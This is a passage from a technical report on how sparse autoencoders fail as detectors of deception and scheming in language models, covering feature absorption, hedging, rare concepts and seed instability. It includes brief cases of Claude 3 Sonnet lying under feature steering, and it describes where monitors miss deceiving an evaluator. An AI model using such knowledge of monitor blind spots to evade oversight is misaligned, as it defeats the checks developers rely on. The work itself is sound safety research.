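Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working latents. For the largest SAE, that frequency is roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

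The largest dictionary also had gaps in subjects the model knew well. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Their method may have missed a few, since it didn't count latents that ranked below fifth or that Claude described badly. Even so, they think it quite likely that their dictionaries are orders of magnitude too small. They estimate that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model.

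This test is hard to repeat for deception. Counting the word "zirconium" gives a fair estimate of how often text mentions zirconium, but people and models usually deceive without using the word "deceive".

### The choice of training text

An SAE might lack a concept because it is rare in the model's training text and the model barely represents it, or because it is rare in the SAE's training text and the SAE fails to learn it. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, because the two sets of text were very similar and both explanations led to the same predictions.

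In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues isolated the effect of training data by using one model, the small chatbot Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, and changing only the SAE's training text. They trained one SAE on the Pile, a large general collection of text, and another on real chatbot conversations. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. They then checked how well each SAE represented the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests.

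It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate this direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did. The closest Pile latent often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to represent mentions of harm in general. The best chat latent fired mostly at the end of a harmful request, just before the model refused. The model also refused less often with the chat latent's direction removed than with the Pile latent's removed. This difference would have been hard to predict from standard scores, since the two SAEs explained 81% and 75% of the variance on chat text.

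The training text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on chat text with the base model, before chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the Pile with the chatbot itself. Kissane and colleagues tested only one small model and trained a single SAE on each data set, so the size of the effect may differ in other models. Google DeepMind researchers have also fine-tuned SAEs on chat data to help detect harmful requests.

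Developers can use this dependence on data by adding training text about concepts they want an SAE to learn. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (September 2024) reported that even the SAE with 34 million latents had few that were specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned supplies for making things like bombs and recreational drugs. Anthropic then trained a new SAE on data that included synthetic text about biological weapons. In this SAE, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to passages about modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to the dispersal of viral particles. Anthropic presented this as an early result and didn't report how many such latents the new SAE gained.

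### Scheming as a rare concept

Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries did include latents that sound useful for detecting scheming. Templeton and colleagues found ones for treacherous turns, for biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and for secrecy. When they forced the secrecy latent to five times its normal maximum, Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although a transformer cannot forget a word on request. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the reply, and raising it to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and admit that it couldn't forget. The researchers note that they might not have predicted that this latent would be involved.

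They also warn against reading much into these findings. The model's training text contained many stories of betrayal, so they were not surprised to find latents for it, and a model that can represent lying is not necessarily lying. They say their work does not show that any of the latents are useful for safety. They trained their SAEs without any text in the chat format that Claude uses with its users.

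A dictionary trained on ordinary text may learn scheming mainly as a topic, from novels and essays about dangerous AI, rather than as something the model itself does. There is some evidence that one latent can cover both a topic and instances of it. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a latent for security vulnerabilities fired both on discussions of them and on code that contained one, and Templeton and colleagues hope that safety concepts will generalize in the same way. But in the Pile SAE, the closest latent to refusal responded mostly to the topic of harm, which is evidence against relying on this. That SAE had only 1/32 as many latents as the one with the security latent, however, and a larger one might have learned refusal as well.

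Suppose a model schemes in one of every 10,000 conversations, each conversation has 1,000 tokens, and the relevant feature is active on 10 tokens in each scheming conversation. The feature is then active on one token in a million. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet holds, an SAE with a few million working latents would probably learn the feature, provided its training data included those conversations. If the model schemes in one of every 100 million conversations, the SAE would need about 10 billion working latents.

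Adding examples is also harder for scheming than for biological weapons. Experts already know what text about pathogens looks like, but clear examples of strategic deception are scarce. Developers could invent some, but the SAE would then learn the kinds of scheming they had imagined, and a new model might scheme differently. Relying on examples also gives up much of the SAE's advantage over a linear probe.

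### Concepts that are not single directions

Some features may also lack a latent of their own because no single direction can represent them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature with several dimensions as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into simpler parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. For example, a location feature might split into latitude and longitude, which might be roughly independent, and a "breed of dog" feature might split into separate breeds that are never active together. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

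Their best-known example is the days of the week, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange in order around a circle. The circle matters for the models' calculations. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", the researchers changed the day's position on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and set the rest of the day token's activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

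The sparsity penalty pushes an SAE to break up such a circle. Latent strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs three or four latents to reconstruct a circle of radius 1 exactly, usually with two active at a time. A day halfway between two latents at right angles needs a strength of 0.71 on each, for an L1 penalty of 1.41λ. A latent pointing straight at that day would need a strength of 1, for a penalty of only λ. The SAE therefore tends to learn separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on, and the resulting list doesn't show that they belong together or in what order.

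A continuous circle could use up many more latents. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points spread evenly around one and found that the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents, each covering a shorter arc. They then simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents for data with one very common feature whose error fell slowly as it gained latents. The dictionary covered only 3 million features, because the common one took nearly all the latents. They don't know whether this happens in real models. In their experiments, the loss stopped falling with fewer latents when the points also varied in distance from the center, as the model's weekday representations do.

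In practice, SAEs seem to spread a curved feature unevenly across many latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that some latents respond to narrow stretches of a curve while others overlap and duplicate each other. Looking at one latent at a time rarely reveals the curve's shape.

For weekdays, using separate latents may not lose much. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the representation toward Sunday, as if the circle recorded continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found that clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the representation from one day toward the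 next hardly changed the hour that the model predicted. If the model uses seven separate states, seven latents describe them fairly well and omit only their order. A continuous concept would be harder to monitor. If a model represented its suspicion of being tested as a position on a curve, for example, an alarm would have to combine several latents. None of these studies looked for such a curve for deception.

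### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is a larger dictionary, but results from Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that the resources needed to train it grow quickly. If an SAE needs some fixed number of examples to learn a concept, then both the dictionary and the training data have to grow in proportion to the number of features.

A cheaper option is to specialize. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started with about 9,200 tokens of physics text, used them to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a general collection, and fine-tuned an existing SAE on the result. Its latents represented more of the rare physics words than those of an SAE fine-tuned on the whole collection. They also tried replacing the average loss with a "tilted" loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

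L(t) = (1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

For four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 9, the ordinary average is 3, but the tilted loss at *t* = 1 is about 7.6. Training therefore gives more weight to the fourth example. As a result, the SAE detects more of the rare concepts, but its latents are less precise. The method also requires someone to choose the topic in advance.

Other proposals change how SAEs learn without choosing a topic. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) divides the latents into groups and adjusts their biases so that each group fires at its own target rate, which leaves some latents free for rare concepts. Vafaii and colleagues rescale the training updates to cancel the effect of frequency, and replace the encoder with a repeated search for the best latents. Their method recovered rare features in synthetic data better than standard SAEs did. On Gemma 2 2B, with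 about 524,000 latents, classifiers using a single latent were right 78.9% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the best standard SAE trained on the same amount of data. However, the search needs more computation for every token, and rescaling the updates helps a rare feature only if a latent is available to learn it. The synthetic test of rare features had one latent for every feature, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet probably has far more features than any dictionary built for it so far has latents.

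## Latents that cover or name a concept wrongly

Even when a dictionary contains a latent for a concept, the latent may fire on only some of the concept's cases or mix the concept with others, and its label may describe something else. Several of these faults lower the training loss, so longer training doesn't remove them.

### Four faults on one example

Suppose a model has a feature for animals, a feature for dogs that is active only when the animal feature is, and an unrelated feature for French text. A faithful SAE would have one latent for each. On the word "poodle" in an English text, the "animal" and "dog" latents would both fire. Training can produce four other arrangements:

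| Fault | What the dictionary contains | What fires on "poodle" |
|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting | "Dog", "cat", "horse" and so on, but no latent for animals in general | "Dog" |
| Feature absorption | An "animal" latent that is silent on dogs, and a "dog" latent that also carries the animal direction | "Dog" |
| Feature hedging | An "animal" latent that leans toward dogs, and no "dog" latent | "Animal", more strongly than on "kitten" |
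| Feature composition | "Animal in French text" and "animal in English text" | "Animal in English text" |

Splitting is often harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, who named absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024), found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Both were easy to find, and they can be combined to cover all the words. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still looks sound. Every passage that activates the "animal" latent is about an animal, so only a search for passages that should activate it would reveal that it misses passages about dogs.

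Composition merges several concepts into one latent, which shortens the list of active latents. With ten colors and ten shapes, a faithful dictionary needs 20 latents and uses two of them for each colored shape. A dictionary of 100 fused latents, such as "red triangle", uses only one and reconstructs the activation equally well. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) points out that training for sparsity therefore favors fused latents even when the model handles color and shape separately. A developer looking for a "lying" latent might instead find "lying about money" and "lying about code", with no latent for lies about other subjects.

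### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose the animal feature is active on 10% of tokens, including the 4% of tokens that concern dogs, where the dog feature is also active. The animal and dog features are perpendicular directions **a** and **d**, each of length 1. The activation is then **a** on 6% of tokens, **a** + **d** on 4%, and zero on the rest.

A faithful pair of latents uses one latent on the 6% and two on the 4%:

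L0 = 0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 = 0.14

In an absorbing pair, the "dog" latent has the decoder direction **a** + **d**, so it can reconstruct a dog token alone. The "animal" latent's encoder uses the direction **a** − **d**. Its reading on a dog token is (**a** − **d**) · (**a** + **d**) = 1 − 1 = 0, so it stays silent. Every token now needs at most one latent:

L0 = 0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.10

Both pairs reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the absorbing pair has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favors it. Its "animal" latent fires on only 60% of the tokens where the model represents an animal.

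Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this for the L1 penalty. They let a number δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption) and show that the reconstruction stays perfect throughout. With the frequencies above, the penalty is

0.04 × (2 − δ) + 0.06

which falls steadily from 0.14 to 0.10. Training can therefore reach full absorption in small steps, each of which lowers the loss. The proof allows the "dog" latent to have a longer decoder direction than the others. If every decoder direction must have length 1, the "dog" latent needs a strength of √2 on dog tokens, and the penalty falls only to about 0.117, which is still an improvement.

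The general latent can respond too weakly even when the special concept is not a perfect subset of the general one. In one of the paper's artificial data sets, the special feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent had a strength of 1.00 when the general feature was active alone, but only 0.67 when both features were active. In another data set, where the general feature's strength varied, the general latent fell to 0.22 when both features had a strength of 1, and to zero when the general feature weakened to 0.75. An alarm with a threshold could miss such cases even when the latent is still partly active.

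Suppose the general latent is "deception", the special one is "deceiving an evaluator", and 40% of the tokens on which the model represents deception involve an evaluator. With full absorption, the "deception" latent fires only on the other 60%. A developer who tested it on lies told to customers would see it catch all of them, but it would then miss any deception of the evaluator during a safety evaluation. The "deceiving an evaluator" latent would still fire, so an alarm connected to both latents would work. But the developer would have to know about the second latent, and a large dictionary could have many others like it, each taking over some of the cases.

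### Absorption in language models

Testing for absorption requires a concept whose true cases are all known, so Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activation on the word "dog". For each letter, they trained a linear probe on these activations and picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs they tested, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, had latents that performed as well as the probes.

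One latent at layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of a detector's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it catches). The latent fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. It pointed along the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the first latent, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of that direction.

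The researchers then checked whether the model used this contribution. Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore taken over the role of supplying later layers with the information that the word begins with S.

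To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues counted the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's own latents fired, and where a single other latent, pointing partly along the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of all words that the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they had trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with a lower L0. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out words where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the letter's main latent fires weakly.

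The absorption rate can be very high. Bussmann and colleagues measured 0.49 for a standard type of SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40. First letters may be an unusually bad case, because every word has one, and any latent for a single word can fire in place of the latent for its first letter. Absorption should be lower for a concept with fewer special cases, and the figure of 0.49 shouldn't be applied to deception. But the dependence on dictionary size is a problem for any concept. Developers would enlarge a dictionary to capture rare features, and the additional latents create more cases in which the general ones can fail to fire.

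### Hedging and the wrong L0

Hedging occurs when the dictionary has too few latents. In this example, the frequencies are the same as before, but a single latent has to cover both animals and dogs. If it points along **a**, it reconstructs the 6% of tokens about other animals perfectly but misses **d** on the 4% about dogs, for an average squared error of 0.04. If it points along **a** + 0.5**d** instead, every animal token has a squared error of 0.2, whether or not it concerns a dog. The average falls by half, to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, but the latent no longer matches any feature of the model.

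Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, observed this in a one-latent SAE trained on artificial data. The general feature was active on 25% of inputs, and the special one on a fifth of those. The latent learned about a quarter as much of the special feature as of the general one, close to the 0.24 that the calculation above gives. If two features tend to occur together, a latent for one can pick up some of the other even when neither is a case of the other, though a strong enough L1 penalty sometimes prevents this. If they tend to occur apart, the latent picks up a negative amount of the other feature, and the penalty doesn't prevent this.

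Negative amounts could make a monitor miss deception. Suppose deception is common in the stories an SAE trains on and rare in technical writing. A hedged "deception" latent might then read higher on any story and lower on any technical text. If the model falsified a test report, the technical style could push the latent below its threshold.

To look for hedging in SAEs for language models, the same team trained SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents. They added 64 new latents to each SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the new ones' directions, compared with random directions. Greater movement along the new directions suggests that the old latents had been carrying parts of the new ones. In one SAE, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took part of its direction from an existing latent for the "rel" attribute, which web pages mainly use to link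 to style sheets. Hedging was worst in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but every SAE had some. Absorption is worse in wider SAEs, so no width avoids both errors.

Latents can also mix features when L0 is too low, even if the dictionary is large enough. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial data from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features. An SAE with an L0 of 5 learned mixtures, with a squared error of 2.73. An SAE built from the 50 true features and limited to the same L0 had a higher error, 4.88. They also prove that when L0 is too low, training moves an SAE away from the true dictionary even if it starts there. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at equal sparsity, which in this case would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

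In the artificial data, setting L0 too high also produced mixtures, but many latents remained correct, whereas setting it too low damaged every latent. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, classifiers using a few latents were most accurate at an L0 of about 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most SAEs in use have an L0 that is too low. But the best value may depend on the concept. In the first-letter study, latents did best at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. At an L0 of 200, a person also has to read 200 latents for each token, which weakens the original case for using a sparse list.

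### What Matryoshka SAEs fix

Bussmann and colleagues designed an SAE to prevent absorption and named it after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own. So did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and finally all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

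L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. (The full loss also has a small term that discourages dead latents.) Suppose "animal" is in the smallest dictionary and "dog" is only in a larger one. If "animal" did not activate on dogs, the smallest dictionary would have no latent to reconstruct them with. With the earlier numbers, its squared error on each dog token would rise from 1 to 2. General latents therefore have to activate on every example of their concept, and specific latents can add detail.

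The team compared this design with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens. Both SAEs had an L0 of 40 and took activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B as input.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50% longer |

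The Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction, but they were also better at isolating single concepts. Their latents overlapped less with one another, which suggests less composition. This is good evidence that absorption comes largely from the training objective and that a different objective can reduce it.

But the innermost dictionary is itself a narrow SAE, so it hedges. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso describe the Matryoshka design as trading absorption for hedging. Hedging adds some of the special feature to a general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so they tried giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss to make the two effects partly cancel. In an artificial example with one general feature and three special ones, a weight of 0.25 produced an almost perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the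 next larger one beat both the standard and the Matryoshka SAEs on several tests. The best weight varies between features, so a single setting leaves some of both faults.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add that Matryoshka SAEs still have redundant latents. Most of the evidence that these SAEs reduce absorption comes from spelling, where researchers know the hierarchy in advance. How well the method would protect a general "deception" latent depends on whether that latent is in one of the smaller dictionaries. Rare concepts may be left out of these dictionaries, because training fills the limited space with common ones.

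### How researchers write and score labels

Even a latent that matches one feature perfectly needs an accurate label. A language model writes the label, often using only the passages that activate the latent most strongly. Another model, the judge, then uses the label to predict which of a new set of passages will activate the latent. The accuracy of its predictions is the latent's interpretability score. Bussmann and colleagues scored 1,000 latents this way with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

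The score is a reasonable test of whether the label fits the passages where the latent fires, at least when it fires strongly. It is a much weaker test for cases of the concept that the latent misses. Suppose one passage in 10,000 is deceptive, and a "deception" latent fires on 60% of deceptive passages. The judge sees ten passages that activate the latent and ten random ones. The probability that a random passage is deceptive and missed by the latent is 0.4 × 1/10,000, or 0.00004, so the chance that the judge sees even one such passage is about 1 in 2,500. The latent could therefore get a perfect score while missing 40% of deceptive passages.

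Labeling a latent from the passages that activate it most strongly can also make the label too narrow. For example, a latent might fire strongly on confessions of lying and weakly on apologies of all kinds. Its label would mention only lying, and an alarm with a low threshold would go off at every apology.

### Measuring what latents miss

Sensitivity is the probability that a latent fires on text similar to the text that activates it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured it without labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activated it and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The sensitivity score is the share of new passages that activated the latent. In early trials, adding the latent's automatically generated label to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate it, apparently because some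 labels were too general.

The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of the 2,061 latents scored, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of those, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. Most latents did well, but a user couldn't have identified the ones that didn't from the interpretability score alone.

Low scores could have meant that GPT-4.1 mini wrote poor imitations. To check, people compared passages with a latent's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. Flaws in the latents therefore seem to cause most of the failures.

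Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents averaged between 0.92 and 0.94, and those with about a million averaged between 0.85 and 0.87. Sensitivity fell with size in all seven types of SAE that Tian and colleagues tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. At a given size, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity, which would be expected if having fewer active latents encourages absorption.

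These averages are probably higher than the scores of the latents that a safety team would want. The researchers excluded any latent that didn't yield 15 passages in 2 million tokens of text, which rules out a latent that fires on one token in a million. They also excluded latents that stopped firing when the passages were shortened to about 20 tokens, and a latent for deception might well need more context than that. In the largest SAEs, the two filters removed 79% of the latents. The method can also miss absorption. If a "deception" latent never fires on passages about deceiving an evaluator, none of its 15 examples will involve an evaluator, and GPT-4.1 mini may not write any new passages that do, so the latent could still score close to 1.

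### Do "reasoning" latents represent reasoning?

Researchers also find latents by running a model on two kinds of text and picking the latents that respond most differently to them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents selected this way represent reasoning or only the style in which models write it. Text that works through a problem tends to contain words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a latent that detected only those words would separate such text from other text well.

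The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Reasoning can take many forms, so its representation may spread over many directions, while a word like "wait" has one stable direction. Suppose the word has a strength of 2 along its direction, and the rest of the reasoning has a total length of 2, spread evenly over 100 directions. Each of those directions then has a strength of 0.2. An L1 penalty with λ = 1 removes every signal weaker than 0.5, so the SAE keeps the word and loses the rest of the reasoning. Ma and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the dictionary contains all the right directions. But their proof covers an idealized model, and they offer it as motivation for their experiments.

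The experiments covered 22 configurations, each combining a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. The six models included Gemma 3 12B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason. For each configuration, the team compared reasoning texts with ordinary web text and selected the 100 latents with the largest standardized difference.

They then took web text that contained no reasoning and inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent. Depending on the configuration, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, including small effects. In the main results, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of the latents, so isolated words explain many latents but not all.

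The team tested 248 of the remaining latents with counterexamples. Gemini 3 Pro analyzed the passages that activated each latent most strongly and proposed what the latent might be detecting. It then wrote passages without reasoning that fit this proposal, and paraphrased real reasoning in a different style. A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the latent at more than half of the latent's previous maximum. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find at least three of each.

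None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given". The test was demanding, since Gemini could keep adjusting its passages until the latent gave the wrong result, and some detectors that work well on ordinary text might also have failed it. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to individual latents, because the models might represent reasoning through many latents at once. In a small experiment, they amplified three of the latents, and accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 38% to between 14% and 33%. This doesn't settle whether those latents represent reasoning, because forcing any latent to be very active could disrupt a model.

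The same error can occur with latents for deception. Deceptive and honest examples usually also differ in vocabulary and tone, so comparing them can select a latent for words like "secretly". Researchers have found latents labeled "deception" that do not activate while a model lies. A better check would follow the reasoning study by adding words associated with deception to honest text and removing them from dishonest text.

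### Why SAEs misread steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. They often compute it by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. Researchers can run a steering vector through an SAE to look for the concepts it contains. In earlier work on GPT-2 XL, however, some of the resulting latents had no apparent connection to the behavior, and removing them sometimes made the steering work better. Reconstructed vectors also often failed to steer the model as the originals did.

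*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) gives two reasons why SAEs can decompose steering vectors incorrectly. First, steering vectors are unlike the activations on which the SAE trained. Subtracting one set of activations from another to make a steering vector cancels whatever the two sets share, including the average activation to which the SAE's biases are adapted. Second, a steering vector can point away from a feature, and an SAE can't represent this because the strengths it assigns to features are never negative.

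The toy SAE from the start of the report shows how the second problem can mislead. Suppose the average activation is (4, 0, 0) for French text without legal language and (0, 2, 0) for English legal text. The steering vector from the English legal text to the French text is (4, −2, 0), which means "more French, less legal". The "French text" latent has a reading of 4, and the "legal language" latent has a reading of −2, which the SAE sets to zero. But the "cookery" latent points along (0.6, −0.8, 0), so its reading is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The SAE therefore represents the vector as "French text, cookery", although neither set of prompts was about food.

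A developer who decomposed an "honesty" steering vector could be misled in the same way, because much of such a vector's effect may be to reduce something. Running the SAE on the two sets of prompts separately and then subtracting the latents' average strengths would avoid both problems, because the SAE would receive only ordinary activations and the differences could be negative. Any absorption, hedging or mislabeling in the latents would still affect the result.

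## Whether the latents are the model's own units

Latents may not correspond to units of the model at all. This doubt is more basic than the faults described so far, which we discussed as if the model had a correct list of features that the SAE copies badly. Bricken and colleagues started from the premise that researchers must first find the right components of a network to study. They argued that individual neurons are not natural units for human understanding and proposed latents as a better choice. But an SAE will produce a dictionary for any set of vectors, because its training rewards only short and accurate summaries.

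If the model uses a "deception" unit whenever it deceives someone, a latent that matches this unit should also detect deception in situations nobody has tested. But a latent that only summarizes patterns in the SAE's training text may have no fixed relation to deception anywhere else.

The claim that SAEs discover a model's own units can be tested. If it is true, two SAEs trained on the same model should find mostly the same latents, and an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should find little of interest.

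### Different random starts, different dictionaries

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data and changed only the seed. In one test, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them when trained on a feedforward network (the part of a layer that contains its neurons) in Llama 3 8B. They saw the same pattern in three language models, with two data sets and several types of SAE. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity.

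In an earlier post, EleutherAI reported that about 53% of latents in TopK SAEs overlapped between training runs. The overlap was lower for wider SAEs. Many of the unshared latents were still interpretable, so a latent with a clear meaning in one run may be absent from another.

Two SAEs could share few latents even if all their latents were correct, because each might learn a different subset of the model's features. If the model had 437,000 features and each SAE learned a random 131,000 of them, two SAEs would share 30% of their latents. But larger random samples would overlap more, and EleutherAI found that larger SAEs overlap less. It seems more likely that every run learns the most frequent features, and that the additional latents in a wide SAE represent rare features or arbitrary subdivisions of common ones. In either case, a developer who found no "deception" latent in one SAE might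 find one by training another.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Although individual latents often did not reappear, the spaces they spanned mostly did. Different SAEs may therefore capture much of the same information but divide it differently among their latents.

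### One direction, many perfect dictionaries

In some cases, we can't tell from the data which dictionary is right. Language models produce extremely large activations on a few tokens, often including the first one in a text, and these can put most of the variance in a layer along a single direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan found that this direction carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

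They prove that, of the infinitely many TopK SAEs that can perfectly reconstruct activations along a single direction, two can have latents almost at right angles to each other. For example, these three dictionaries all reconstruct the activation (4, 0, 0):

| Dictionary | Latent directions | Strengths | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| B | (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0) | 4 and 4 | 8 |
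| C | (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87) | 4 and 4 | 8 |

In B and C, the parts that point away from the activation cancel out. Delisle and Tan count a latent as shared if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a latent in the other SAE. The highest similarity between latents from any two of these dictionaries is 0.5, so by this standard they share no latents. TopK with *k* = 2 doesn't favor any of these dictionaries, but an L1 penalty would favor A because its strengths have the smallest sum.

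The cancellation also makes the latents in B and C look more important than they are. If a researcher switches off one of the latents in B, the reconstruction becomes about (2, 3.5, 0). It has a large component that the original activation lacked, which could disrupt the model's predictions. That disruption would come from how this SAE divided up the direction, so it wouldn't show that the model uses the latent as a unit.

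Delisle and Tan found this effect in real models. They trained several SAEs on each model with different seeds, then ranked the latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Four other models showed a similar reversal. The two Gemma 2 models did not. Their main direction was the least dominant, and about 90% of their top 50 latents had a match. Researchers use rankings like this to choose latents for circuit tracing, so in an affected model they could build an explanation from latents that another run would not contain.

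The dominant direction also distorts the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If it carries a share *w* of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

FVU outside the direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

The SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but nearly all of that variance lies along one direction. They missed 33% of the variance outside it, which could include information about deception.

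Two remedies made the important latents much more reproducible. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterward raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK raised the share in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed the reconstruction error by less than 1%. But the overlap between whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68% after the direction was removed, so massive activations explain only part of the dependence on the seed.

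Agreement between runs would not prove that the latents are correct, either. Absorption lowers the training loss, so every run may learn an "animal" latent that doesn't activate on dogs. L1 penalties increase agreement between runs, but they also encourage absorption.

### Recovering known features

Artificial data allows a more direct test, because researchers know which features they put in. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues created 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE and gave each the correct number of latents and the correct L0. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

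In the first version of the data, all features were equally frequent. The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. The authors think TopK's strict limit on the number of latents per activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

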